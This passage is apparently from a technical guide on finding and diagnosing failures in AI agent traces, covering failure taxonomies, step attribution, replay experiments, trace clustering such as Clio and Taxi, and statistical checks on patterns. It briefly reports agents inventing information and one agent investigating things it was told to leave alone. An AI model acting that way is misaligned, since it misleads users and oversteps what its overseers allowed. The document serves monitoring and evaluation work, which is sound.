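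| Intent not supported | No tool existed for the request | 5.1% |
| Invention of new information | The agent added, changed or dropped information without grounds | 2.6% |
| System failure | The agent could not reach a tool | 2.6% |
| Invalid invocation | The agent made a malformed tool call | 0% |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety or access rule blocked the agent | 0% |

People can apply these categories consistently. Three annotators labelled the same 30 traces, and their pairwise kappa averaged 0.89. The percentages are much less certain, since 33.3% of 39 runs is only 13 runs, all by an agent that used GPT-4o.

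Of the shop's four runs, run 1 is clearly an adherence failure, run 2 a misinterpretation and run 3 a case of under-specified intent. Run 4 fits none of the nine labels in this list, because the tool was available but returned outdated data. A judge that had to choose one of them would probably attribute the failure to the agent.

### How AdaMAST derives a list from traces

Cemri and colleagues argue that such gaps are unavoidable, because nobody can list in advance the failures that depend on a particular system's roles, tools and subject. Their method, AdaMAST, has language models derive the list from the system's own traces. Cemri and colleagues call the entries codes, and fix only three axes, which correspond to three places where a repair could go:

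- System-level codes call for repairs to the software around the agents. At the shop, one might be "stops after a tool timeout".
- Role-specific codes call for changes to one agent's role or one phase of the work, for example "pays before the checking phase has finished".
- Domain-specific codes call for knowledge of the subject, for example "counts the return period from the wrong date".

The pipeline has four phases:

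1. Analysis. Models study a sample of traces to identify the subject, its common errors and the roles that agents play. Ordinary code searches for signals such as loops, refusals and cut-off output.
2. Curation. Models propose codes for each axis separately, in two passes. They can start from general expectations about systems and subjects, but keep a code only if the traces support it. Role-specific codes come entirely from the traces, so a system without distinct roles gets none.
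3. Consolidation. Models merge duplicates, check that each code is on the right axis and look for gaps. Across 203 runs of the pipeline, the median list shrank from 24 codes to 20.
4. Agreement gate. Four models independently look for errors in five traces that the pipeline has set aside. They keep errors that at least two of them found, assign each to an axis and then to a code, and discuss disagreements for up to two rounds. The list passes if the average kappa between pairs of models reaches 0.75 and coverage reaches 0.70. If it fails, the pipeline merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for at most five rounds.

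The gate tests whether different models use the list the same way. As Cemri and colleagues stress, "it does not certify that its codes are correct". For example, all four models might label run 4 "agent misreads the policy" and agree perfectly, even though the agent read the policy correctly. The gate also measures kappa for broad areas of failure, so two models can agree by this measure while choosing different codes within an area.

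### How far the lists differ, and whether experts agree

To find out whether AdaMAST adapts to its material, Cemri and colleagues compared the lists it produced for six domains, using the Jaccard index:

overlap = codes in both lists ÷ distinct codes in the two lists together

The overlap between the lists averaged 0.14 across the six domains. Two lists of 20 codes have this overlap if they share 5 codes, because together they contain 35 distinct codes and 5/35 = 0.14. When the researchers mapped the codes to broad families such as looping and format violations, the overlap rose to 0.50. General lists can therefore capture many broad kinds of failure, but they lack the detail needed to identify a fix.

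Testing correctness requires labels from people. Cemri and colleagues used traces from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 148 research and programming traces. Madvil and colleagues tested their span-by-span method on the same dataset. Four annotators with software-engineering expertise had marked the errors, which took 30 to 40 minutes per trace. They recorded each error's location, category, description and level of impact. The categories, of which there are about 20, cover reasoning, planning and system execution.

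A panel of four models labelled the 117 research traces once with TRAIL's categories and once with 29 codes from AdaMAST. Kappa with the experts was 0.516 for TRAIL's categories and 0.682 for AdaMAST's codes. The higher agreement with AdaMAST's codes is surprising because the experts had used TRAIL's categories. Overlapping definitions may explain part of the gap. Madvil and colleagues point out that TRAIL's "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" describe nearly the same failure but belong to different areas, so a model that picks one when the experts picked the other counts as disagreeing even at the broadest level.

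The result covers only the three broad areas, so it does not show that individual codes are right. It also counts a label even if only one of the four models gave it. Kappa for AdaMAST's codes fell to 0.500 when two models had to agree and to 0.307 when three did. Requiring the models to cite evidence and discuss their labels raised the two-model figure to 0.725.

### Gains over fixed lists and free text

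Cemri and colleagues also tested whether the lists help to improve agents. In one experiment, a program repeatedly rewrote an agent system after reading a diagnosis of its failed runs. In another, two coding agents paused during their work to check their recent steps for known failures. In a third, a judge picked the best of five finished attempts. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

| Use | Free-text criticism | MAST | AdaMAST |
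|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an agent system, 655 olympiad problems | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| Self-checks by SWE-agent, 50 tasks | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Self-checks by Claude Code, 150 sessions | Not tested | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Picking the best attempt, 89 terminal tasks | Not tested | 68.5% | 73.0% |

In the rewriting experiment, AdaMAST beat free text by 3.5 to 7.5 points on four other benchmarks. The evidence that a named list helps more than free text is fairly consistent, although some of these benchmarks had only 30 or 40 problems.

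The advantage over MAST is small, at one task for SWE-agent and five sessions for Claude Code. The olympiad result comes from a single rewriting run per method. In the experiment with finished attempts, a list derived from olympiad mathematics scored 74.2%, slightly above the 73.0% for the list derived from the terminal tasks. The gain there therefore probably did not come from a better match to the tasks.

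A code can also apply to a run that succeeds. Among tasks with both passing and failing attempts, the median passing attempt matched three codes and the median failing attempt four. When a model had to go through the list code by code before predicting whether a run had succeeded, its balanced accuracy on mathematics problems dropped by 0.13 to 0.24, because it treated harmless slips as failures. The shop should therefore decide separately whether a trace failed and which modes it contains.

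### Naming the step that caused the failure

A failure mode describes what kind of mistake the agent made, but a developer also needs to know where it happened. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for testing how well mistakes can be located, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

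The dataset defines the responsible step through a hypothetical correction. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a run τ, replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run τ′. Step *t* is a decisive error if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for this step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. Only the second figure is relevant to a system with a single agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026)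 notes that the agent is easier to identify, because a guess at the wrong step still gives the right agent if that agent took both steps.

Newer methods do much better on short runs. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, convert the log into a graph of steps, check it separately for each of ten failure modes, and then choose among the candidates:

| | Runs of up to 10 steps | Runs of 5 to 130 steps |
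|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| Best result with GPT-4o, 2025 | 26% | 9% |
| Best result of Bi and colleagues, 2026 | 78% | 34% |

The 26% comes from a test in which GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, which live traffic doesn't provide, the best result was 17%. Attribution can still be useful in aggregate. In the long runs, all three 2025 methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs.

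TRAIL requires a method to report the location and category of every error. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18% of the time on research traces and 5% on programming traces. In 2026 Madvil and colleagues reached 62% and 64% by having GPT-5.4 judge each span in a separate call. The same model reached 15% and 1% when it read the whole trace in one call.

This measure is the share of reported errors that match a human label, so it doesn't penalise missed errors. The lead is smaller on a score for error categories that does penalise them, at 0.55 against 0.43 on research traces and 0.70 against 0.50 on programming traces. Another model also had to translate the researchers' findings into TRAIL's categories. Still, the results show that dividing up the work can help far more than switching to a newer model.

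### Why "the first wrong step" can be ill-defined

Some of the remaining errors come from the question itself, because an agent can make a mistake and then repair it. In one Who&When run, the human label marks a failure by the web-browsing agent. But Barke and colleagues found that the system recovered by switching to its file-reading agent and failed permanently only later, when it invented a file path. The definition in Who&When contributes to this problem. If every step after a correction may change, then correcting almost any early mistake could lead to success, even if that mistake did no lasting harm.

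Other researchers define the target differently. Barke and colleagues look for the earliest failure without a recovery, while Bi and colleagues choose the failure whose later effects best explain the outcome. A method that follows one dataset's definition can therefore score badly on another dataset.

Later steps can also look worse than the mistake that caused them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination". In an example from the attribution method *DeFA*, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reports the resulting count, which is wrong. *DeFA* and the human label both place the error at step 16.

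A missing step is even harder to locate. Run 1 has no span for the eligibility check that the agent skipped, so one annotator might mark the refund and another might mark the model call that chose it. TRAIL's labels contain a similar inconsistency. When an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments, the annotators marked the tool span in two steps and the model span in the next two.

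The answer can also depend on which component was responsible for preventing the failure. The payment tool could have stopped all four refunds if it had checked them against the current policy and asked which kettle leaked, but the shop never made it responsible for those checks. Jarmak faults a later check for missing an error only if that check was supposed to catch it. Sometimes no single step is wrong, as when two agents each make a valid change but the changes conflict when the system combines them.

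Judges have trouble with such cases too. *MAESTRO* found that judges with identical inputs and failure definitions could still disagree about the detailed cause. Jarmak recommends that models suggest likely steps, but that a named person approve any diagnosis that leads to a repair or assigns blame.

### Replaying the run with one step changed

An experiment can test a diagnosis more directly than another reading of the trace. For run 2, the shop could do the following:

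1. Restore the agent and its data to the point just before the eligibility result, in a test environment where the payment tool moves no money.
2. Continue the run 20 times without changing anything, because the agent's choices vary.
3. Replace "W2" with "Not eligible: return window closed" and continue another 20 times.
4. Compare how often the agent pays.

If it pays in 16 of the unchanged runs and in 1 of the changed ones, the unexplained code is very likely the cause. If it still pays in 15 of the changed runs, the shop should look for another cause.

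*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) automates a related test. It has the same agent choose the suspected step again, continues the run and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. This shows whether the result depended on a choice the agent might have made differently. The test can miss a mistake the agent makes every time, because the agent would repeat it when choosing again. In that case, the shop has to supply the correct step itself.

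When either of two faults is enough to cause a failure, correcting only one has no effect. Suppose the agent misreads the eligibility code, and its instructions also tell it to pay anyone who complains twice. The wrong refund occurs in 80% of replays. The rate stays at 80% if only one fault is corrected and falls to 0% if both are, so testing one correction at a time would miss both faults. *Causal Agent Replay* handles such interactions with Shapley values, which average the effect of a correction over every order in which the corrections could be made. Here each correction lowers the rate by 0 points if it comes first and by 80 if it comes second, so each fault has a Shapley value of 40 points. The paper validates the method on artificial cases with known causes.

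Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, rerun the whole task instead and look for actions that recur in failed runs. They adapt a family of formulas from software debugging. One of these, Ochiai, is

suspicion = *f* / √(*F* × *n*)

where *F* is the number of failed runs, *f* the number of failed runs that contain the action, and *n* the number of all runs that contain it. Suppose 6 of 10 reruns fail. An imprecise web search that occurs in all 6 failures and 1 success scores 6/√(6 × 7) = 0.93. A "file not found" message that occurs in 2 failures and 2 successes scores 2/√(6 × 4) = 0.41.

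In one of the paper's examples, a judge that read the log attributed the failure to such a message, but the real cause was an inaccurate search that had raised no error. The method found the right step in 29% of the Who&When runs. It shows only which actions accompany failure, so it can't distinguish the real mistake from a harmless action that always follows it.

Testing each of six steps with 20 replays, plus 20 unchanged runs for comparison, takes 140 runs of the agent. The shop would therefore replay traces only for diagnoses that could lead to a major repair, such as a redesign of the eligibility tool.

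## Grouping traces by clustering

A person who reads 100 traces will usually miss a rare failure mode. Clustering can cover far more traffic, because an algorithm groups similar traces and a person reads only a few from each group. The team doesn't have to list the failures beforehand, but it does have to decide what makes two traces similar.

### Clio and the usual pipeline

Most systems of this kind resemble Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, built to study how people use Anthropic's chatbot. Clio made the approach well known for AI conversations, although its makers cite earlier systems that did much the same with other text. The usual steps are:

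1. Summarise. A small model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question in a sentence or two. One of Clio's questions is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"
2. Embed. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Clio's embeddings have 768 numbers.
3. Reduce dimensions. An algorithm such as UMAP compresses the embeddings to fewer numbers while trying to keep neighbours together. Some systems cluster the compressed version. Clio clusters the full embeddings and uses UMAP only to draw a map.
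4. Cluster. An algorithm groups nearby embeddings. Clio uses k-means, explained below.
5. Name. A larger model writes a title and description for each cluster. In Clio it receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest ones outside it, so that the name fits this cluster and not its neighbours.
6. Assign. A new trace goes through the first two steps and joins the cluster with the nearest centre.

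Clio can produce thousands of clusters, so it also arranges them in a hierarchy with a few dozen broad categories at the top.

To test the method, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. At 2024 prices, processing 100,000 conversations, each 1,000 tokens long, cost about $49, including $45 for the summaries. By the same calculation, the shop would pay about $124 a day for traces of 4,000 tokens.

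Clustering can reveal problems that no single conversation shows. Clio found a large group of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a judge that grades one trace at a time would have passed them all, but the accounts turned out to be working together to abuse the service.

Clusters can also show where an evaluator makes mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the conversations in each cluster with how concerning Claude rated them. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. This comparison treated Claude's ratings as correct. The shop could instead use human labels to look for kinds of request on which its judge raises many false alarms.

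### Privacy thresholds

Analysts who use Clio for research see only cluster descriptions and counts. Four layers of protection keep the conversations private. The summarising model leaves out names and other identifying details. Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so one person with hundreds of conversations can't form a cluster alone. The model that names the clusters must also omit private information, and a final model removes descriptions that still contain some. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the share with private information fell from about 10% in the raw text to 1.5% in the summaries and zero in the cluster descriptions.

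Anthropic has not published the minimum sizes. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), on a pilot with outside researchers, reports that privacy testers could not identify any user from the released clusters, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially. The layers offer no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an attacker can defeat them all at once. *Urania* (2025) instead uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much the output can reveal about any one conversation.

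Thresholds also hide rare failures. If the shop required 50 customers per cluster, a failure that affects 10 customers a day could not appear until the shop had pooled five days of traffic. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the thresholds and the final audit, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. A shop that wants to debug its agent must likewise choose between keeping these protections and turning them off while restricting who sees the results.

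### Six refunds and two questions

The question in the first step largely decides what the clusters will contain. Here are six faulty traces from the shop, each summarised in two ways:

| Trace | What did the customer want? | What went wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund for a kettle | Paid refund, skipped eligibility check |
| 2 | Refund for a jacket | Skipped eligibility check before refund |
| 3 | Refund for a kettle | Paid refund without eligibility check |
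| 4 | Refund for a jacket | Promised an unsupported refund date |
| 5 | Refund for a kettle | Invented a refund date |
| 6 | Refund for a jacket | Promised an invented refund date |

The first question produces two topics, kettles (1, 3 and 5) and jackets (2, 4 and 6). Each topic contains both failures, so a developer can't tell from either one what to fix. The second question should put 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4, 5 and 6 in another. To see how an algorithm could find those groups, we can turn the right-hand column into numbers.

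### Word weights and cosine similarity

An older alternative to an embedding model is to count words and give more weight to the distinctive ones. This is called tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". One common version is

weight = tf × ln[(1 + *N*) / (1 + df)]

where tf is how often the word occurs in the summary, *N* is the number of summaries and df is how many of them contain the word. "Refund" occurs in all six, so its weight is ln(7/7) = 0. "Eligibility", "check" and "date" each occur in three and get 0.56. "Paid", "skipped", "promised" and "invented" occur in two and get 0.85, and "unsupported" gets 1.25. We ignore small words such as "a" and "before".

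Each summary is now a list of weights, or vector, with one position for every word. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ × ‖*y*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two weights for each word and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Traces 5 and 6 share "invented" and "date", so the numerator is 0.85² + 0.56² = 1.03. Their vectors have lengths 1.02 and 1.32, so the similarity is 1.03 / (1.02 × 1.32) = 0.77.

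| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.81 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.47 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.77 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.48 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.19 |
| Any of 1–3 with any of 4–6 | 0 |

The two failures separate cleanly. But traces 4 and 5 describe nearly the same fault and score only 0.19, because tf-idf treats "unsupported" and "invented" as unrelated words. An embedding model would normally place them closer together, so most pipelines now use one.

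Word weights are still useful for naming clusters. In a worked example for developers, OpenAI applies a similar formula to whole clusters to find words that are common in one cluster and rare in the others.

### K-means and density

K-means divides the vectors into *k* groups, where the user chooses *k*. It looks for the division that minimises

total spread = sum over all traces of ‖*x* − *μ*‖²

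Here *x* is a trace's vector and *μ* is the average of the vectors in its cluster, called the centre. The algorithm starts with *k* initial centres and assigns each trace to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its traces, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result can depend on the initial centres, so it may not be the best division.

For the six refunds, with every vector scaled to length 1, the best divisions are:

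| *k* | Best groups | Total spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All six together | 3.83 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 / 4, 5, 6 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 / 4 / 5, 6 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1, 2 / 3 / 4 / 5, 6 | 0.42 |
| 6 | Every trace alone | 0 |

With *k* = 2, k-means recovers the two failures. Dividing the same vectors into kettles and jackets would give a spread of 3.14, almost as bad as not dividing them at all.

HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, finds crowded regions separated by emptier ones without requiring the user to specify the number of clusters. As the algorithm lowers the density required to form a cluster, groups appear, grow and eventually merge. It keeps the groups that last through a large drop in the required density and labels traces outside them as noise. This suits failures, which may form a few tight groups among many one-off mistakes. But the user still has to choose a minimum cluster size. With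 a minimum of four, HDBSCAN could not find either group of three refunds.

### Asking what went wrong when nothing did

Most of the shop's traces are sound, so the second question can't simply be asked of all of them. Anthropic warns that a model asked to criticise every conversation will find fault with all of them. The clusters then overstate how often and how badly things go wrong. At the shop, thousands of sound refunds might end up in a cluster called "Failed to offer further help".

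Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the problem conversations before clustering. Cluster names can still exaggerate harm, because Clio's naming prompt favors labels that clearly describe it. Anthropic gives the example of ordinary legal guidance being labeled "uncredentialed legal advice".

Even good descriptions of failures can cluster by topic. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) had a model explain why kitchen robots had failed, then ran BERTopic on the explanations. BERTopic is a standard tool that embeds texts, clusters them and extracts keywords. One cluster's keywords included "water", "mug" and "pot", and another's included "bread", "slice" and "toaster". A language model then gave the clusters vague labels such as "Robot task failures" and "Robot action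 errors".

Gupta and colleagues got more useful categories, such as perception failures and planning failures, by having a language model sort the explanations directly. The shop could also tell its summarising model to leave the product out of its summaries. When building a taxonomy of coding agents' mistakes, Dar similarly hid file names, paths and programming languages from the model that looked for the mistakes.

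### AgentCompass: clustering diagnosed errors

Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCompass*, diagnose errors before they cluster anything. Their system, a product of the company FutureAGI, works like this:

1. A language model plans which parts of a trace to inspect, then looks for errors and labels each one from a fixed taxonomy. The five main groups are reasoning, safety, tools, workflow, and a lack of planning or self-correction.
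2. An embedding model turns the main features of each error into a vector.
3. HDBSCAN groups the errors from many traces.
4. Errors that HDBSCAN labels as noise join the most suitable cluster if their probability of belonging to it is high enough.
5. Developers track each cluster as an issue to fix.

The clusters group errors rather than whole traces, so one trace can belong to several clusters. If the agent skips the eligibility check and also invents a payment date, the trace counts towards both problems, whereas a single summary of the trace might mention only one.

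The clusters depend on the diagnoses, which are often wrong. On TRAIL, the dataset of human-marked errors, AgentCompass got both the location and the category right 24% of the time on research traces and 5% on programming traces. Kartik and colleagues point out that some of its apparent false alarms were real errors that the annotators had missed. The benchmark did not test the clustering. The paper reports good results from customer trials but gives no figures, so we don't know how often an AgentCompass cluster corresponds to one real problem.

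The fourth step makes the list of issues tidier, but an unusual error may be the first example of a new failure mode, and attaching it to an old cluster makes it harder to notice.

### Taxi: clustering every step

Dar's Taxi embeds every step and groups the embeddings with k-means. A generative model then names each cluster from a small sample. Covering all the traffic is affordable because the generative model doesn't read each trace. But without a summary focused on the fault, a step's embedding reflects whatever its text contains.

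Taxi can assign steps to categories in three ways. Dar compares them with using a generative model:

| Method | Cost per step | If the categories change | Coverage | What defines a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Low, paid once | Cheap to reassign | Full | Closeness to a centre |
| Text pattern | None | Cheap to reassign | Partial | Exact wording |
| Decision model | Medium | Run the model again | Full | A written definition |
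| Generative model | High | Run the model again | Full | A written definition |

The comparison gives no prices, and Dar still describes the decision-model route as experimental. One taxonomy can combine the methods. At the shop, a text pattern could first select every call to the refund tool at no cost. Embeddings could then group those calls, and a decision model could identify those in a category that is easy to define but hard to recognise by wording, such as "pays despite an unclear result".

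Clustering steps doesn't reveal steps that were skipped. A skipped eligibility check leaves nothing to embed, and the refund that follows looks like any other. But once every step has a category, the shop can count how often each category follows another, and the skipped check appears as a direct transition from "policy lookup" to "refund". Dar uses such transition counts to compare agents, though not to find skipped steps.

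### Five cases from production

Dar lists five problems that users of Taxi found through clusters:

| What the cluster contained | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Searches that returned nothing | A tool reported valid search patterns as having no match |
| Steps outside the assigned task | The agent had investigated things it was told to leave alone |
| Repeated lookups of the same infrastructure fact | Every run worked out again something that never changed |
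| "Tool not found", retries, then giving up | Nobody had installed a tool that the agent expected |
| Almost identical login failures | An access token was no longer valid |

The first case is the best evidence for clustering. The agent received a plausible "no matches found", tried something else and often finished the task. No single run looked faulty, but many identical empty searches in one place looked suspicious. In the third case, likewise, each lookup was harmless and only the total was wasteful. The login failures are weaker evidence, since an ordinary count of error messages might have found them too.

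In three of the five cases, a tool or its setup was at fault, so changing the agent's prompt would not have addressed the cause. Most of the cases came from the simple k-means version of Taxi.

These are anecdotes from the system's makers, whose colleagues use it. Dar doesn't report how many clusters people inspected without finding anything, or whether another method would have found the same problems sooner.

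### Two taxonomies of the same steps

Dar also applied Taxi to the four models' runs on the SastBench security warnings. The 10,515 runs contain 87,140 steps, and Dar sorted them in two ways.

The first taxonomy classifies steps by behaviour, using text patterns to separate them by tool and by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data through a program or recovering from an error. It has 29 categories at the lowest level. The second classifies steps by subject. It divides them by tool, then uses k-means to group them by the code under discussion, such as database queries or web forms, and has 36 categories at the lowest level.

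The taxonomy by subject showed that all four models were right only about a quarter of the time on warnings about code that runs in the browser and warnings about network security. They were almost always right about third-party and non-production code. The taxonomy by behaviour showed that runs that reached the step limit contained two to three times the usual share of searches for where a symbol was defined. Dar concludes that the symbol-lookup tool, rather than the model, needs fixing.

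The shop could also use both taxonomies. A behaviour taxonomy could reveal refunds that follow an unclear eligibility result, and a subject taxonomy could show that most of those refunds involve orders with two items.

### When the summary omits the fault

If a summary reads "Refunded €60 for a kettle" whether or not the agent checked eligibility, no clustering algorithm can separate the two cases. Staff at Anthropic found 96% of 200 Clio summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations with several requests left some of them out. But these summaries described requests, and explaining a failure is harder. The best model that Gupta and colleagues tested was told when each robot failure occurred, and its explanation matched the expert's for 76% of simulated failures and 57% of real ones, according to a judge.

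The shop can test its summaries the same way it tests a judge's view of the trace, by planting a fault in a trace and checking whether the summary shows it. If the summary leaves the fault out, code can add the missing fact, such as "eligibility check: none", before the summary is embedded. OpenAI's worked example builds a compact document for each trace from the agents involved, the review findings and the final state. OpenAI stresses that the contents of this document limit which patterns clustering can find.

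### Too many clusters or too few

The total spread always falls as *k* rises, so the shop can't use it to choose the number of clusters. In the refund example, going from two clusters to three halves the spread but splits the invented dates into two groups that need the same repair. Anthropic notes that repeating a run on the same conversations produces different clusters, partly because the model words its summaries differently.

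One way to test the clusters is to cluster the traces several times, with different starting centres and values of *k*, and see which pairs stay together. With *k* = 2, six pairs of refund traces share a cluster. Four of those pairs stay together when *k* rises to 3, including all three pairs of skipped checks, so the skipped checks are a more stable group than the invented dates.

Taxi looks for split themes by comparing cluster centres, and by default reports pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. This can miss a split caused by different wording. In the refund example, the similarity between trace 4 and the centre of traces 5 and 6 is only 0.36, although a person reading the three descriptions side by side would immediately merge them.

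A cluster can also mix several faults. The traces nearest the centre can look consistent even when those at the edge are about something else. Taxi's instructions for building a taxonomy with an agent require reading traces from both the centre and the edge, and splitting the cluster if they differ. The instructions suggest starting with roughly 8 to 30 top-level clusters and adjusting from there.

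Cluster sizes are a poor measure of how common a failure is, because they change with all these choices. Anthropic recommends using clusters to learn what kinds of conversation exist, and a classifier with fixed categories to count them.

### Rare failures

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. K-means must assign every trace to a cluster, so a rare failure usually ends up in a much larger cluster of other traces. Suppose 10 traces with a new fault fall into a cluster of 1,000 ordinary refunds, and the naming model receives 50 random summaries from that cluster. There is a 60% chance that the sample includes none of the 10. If it includes one, the cluster's name will still describe the other 49.

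The shop can improve its odds of finding the fault by clustering only the traces that the judge flags. If the judge catches 70% of failures and flags 13% of all traffic, about 7 of the 10 faulty traces would remain among 13,000, making the fault about five times as concentrated. This works only if the judge's rubric covers the fault at least loosely. The shop can also pool several weeks of traffic or re-cluster a large group on its own. If it uses HDBSCAN, someone should read a sample of the traces labeled as noise, because a small new failure is likely to be there.

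### Names that rest on a few samples

People tend to work from a cluster's name, but the name reflects only the summaries given to the naming model. In the simple version of Taxi, these summaries come from near the cluster's centre, and the model names each cluster without information about the others. As a result, two clusters can get nearly the same name, or a mixed cluster can get a name that fits only the traces near its centre.

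To check a cluster's name, a reviewer can read 30 random traces from the cluster, excluding those the naming model used, and count how many fit the name. Even if all 30 fit, up to about 10% of the cluster might not. When Anthropic's staff checked Clio's clusters, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in theirs. Anthropic has since warned against applying that figure to clusters based on judgments of the model's behaviour or the user's feelings, because the check covered only topics.

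Such checks require access to the traces. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that the error is hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside researchers first tested their questions on public conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. The shop should therefore test its questions on its own traces.

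### Old categories and new traffic

Once a taxonomy is in use, new traces are sorted into its categories whether or not they fit. Suppose the shop introduces a paid warranty, and the agent starts charging customers for repairs that should be free. k-means assigns each of these traces to the nearest existing cluster, perhaps "wrong refund amount", so the chart shows an old problem getting worse rather than a new problem appearing. Dar lists outdated taxonomies among Taxi's limitations.

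The shop can look for this by recording how similar each new trace is to its cluster's centre. It first finds the similarity that 95% of the original traces exceeded. If traffic stays the same, about 5% of new traces should fall below that level. A rise to 12% would mean that many traces no longer fit their clusters, and someone should read those first. Text patterns and decision models make the problem easier to see, because they can leave a trace unassigned.

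If the poorly fitting traces share a theme, the shop adds a category or clusters recent traffic again. It should then reassign the old traces to the new categories, or the charts will show a jump on the day of the change. Taxi keeps numbered versions of each taxonomy for this reason, and can sort old traces with a new version or new traces with an old one.

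## Confirming a pattern and turning it into a check

A cluster only suggests that some traces have something in common. Suppose the shop clusters the 100 refunds a day that lack an eligibility check, and the naming model labels the largest cluster "Skips the check when the customer gives a purchase date". Before anyone rewrites a prompt because of that label, the claim needs a measured frequency, a comparison group and traces that a person can open. If the claim is causal, it also needs an experiment in which removing the cause removes the failure.

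Customers gave a purchase date in 75 of the 100 faulty runs, which looks convincing until somebody counts the sound ones. The shop can compare the claim with a rival one on all 20,000 of the day's refund traces (the figures are illustrative):

| Claimed condition | Check skipped when it holds | Check skipped when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gave a purchase date | 75 of 14,000 (0.54%) | 25 of 6,000 (0.42%) |
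| Order contains two items | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 18,000 (0.22%) |

Since 70% of all refund customers give a date, 75 or more of the faulty runs would include a date by chance about one time in six. The second pattern is much stronger, because the agent skips the check nearly 14 times as often on two-item orders.

Even that doesn't prove the second item causes the failure. Two-item orders may come with longer messages or involve products with more complicated policies. To find out, the shop can replay 1,000 stored requests about two-item orders in a test environment, then replay them with the second item removed from the order record. If the agent skips the check 30 times in the first replay and twice in the second, the extra item is very likely the cause.

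### Patterns that come from luck

A model that reads a few failures can nearly always find something they share. Suppose it reads 20 faulty refunds and could notice any of 100 features, such as a greeting, a complaint about delivery or a message sent at night. Each feature occurs in 30% of refund traces and has nothing to do with the fault. Any one of them has a 1.7% chance of turning up in at least 11 of the 20. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

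1 − (1 − 0.017)^100 = 82%

The model could then report, with accurate quotations, that 55% of the failures share a feature found in only 30% of refunds. Testing that claim on the same 20 traces would confirm it, because the model picked the feature for being common in them. In 20 new failures, the feature would again have only a 1.7% chance of appearing at least 11 times.

The shop should therefore test a pattern on different traces from the ones that suggested it. Even on new traces, if the shop tests 40 false patterns at the 5% level, about two will pass. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The two-item pattern would still pass easily, since only about 10 of the 100 failures would fall on such orders by chance.

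### Scouts and investigators

Some systems automate both the proposing and the testing. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe one built at Scale AI, which works as follows:

1. A user asks a question, such as "Why do refund runs fail?" A coordinating model, the orchestrator, sends out several scouts.
2. Each scout is a model that explores a small sample of traces and proposes hypotheses. Its job is breadth.
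3. The orchestrator ranks the hypotheses and gives each of the best ones to an investigator.
4. The investigator has a smaller model extract the relevant feature from every trace. It then compares groups, such as successes and failures, in Python, and labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
5. The orchestrator starts another round or writes the report. Only confirmed findings enter it, each with a frequency and the identifiers of supporting traces.

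The trace text stays in the Python environment, and the models mostly receive aggregated results, so the system can analyse far more text than fits in one prompt. The idea of proposing descriptions from a sample and checking them against the full set is older. Manglik and colleagues name two forerunners: D5 (2023), which looked for differences between two bodies of text, and VibeCheck (2025), which looked for qualitative differences between language models.

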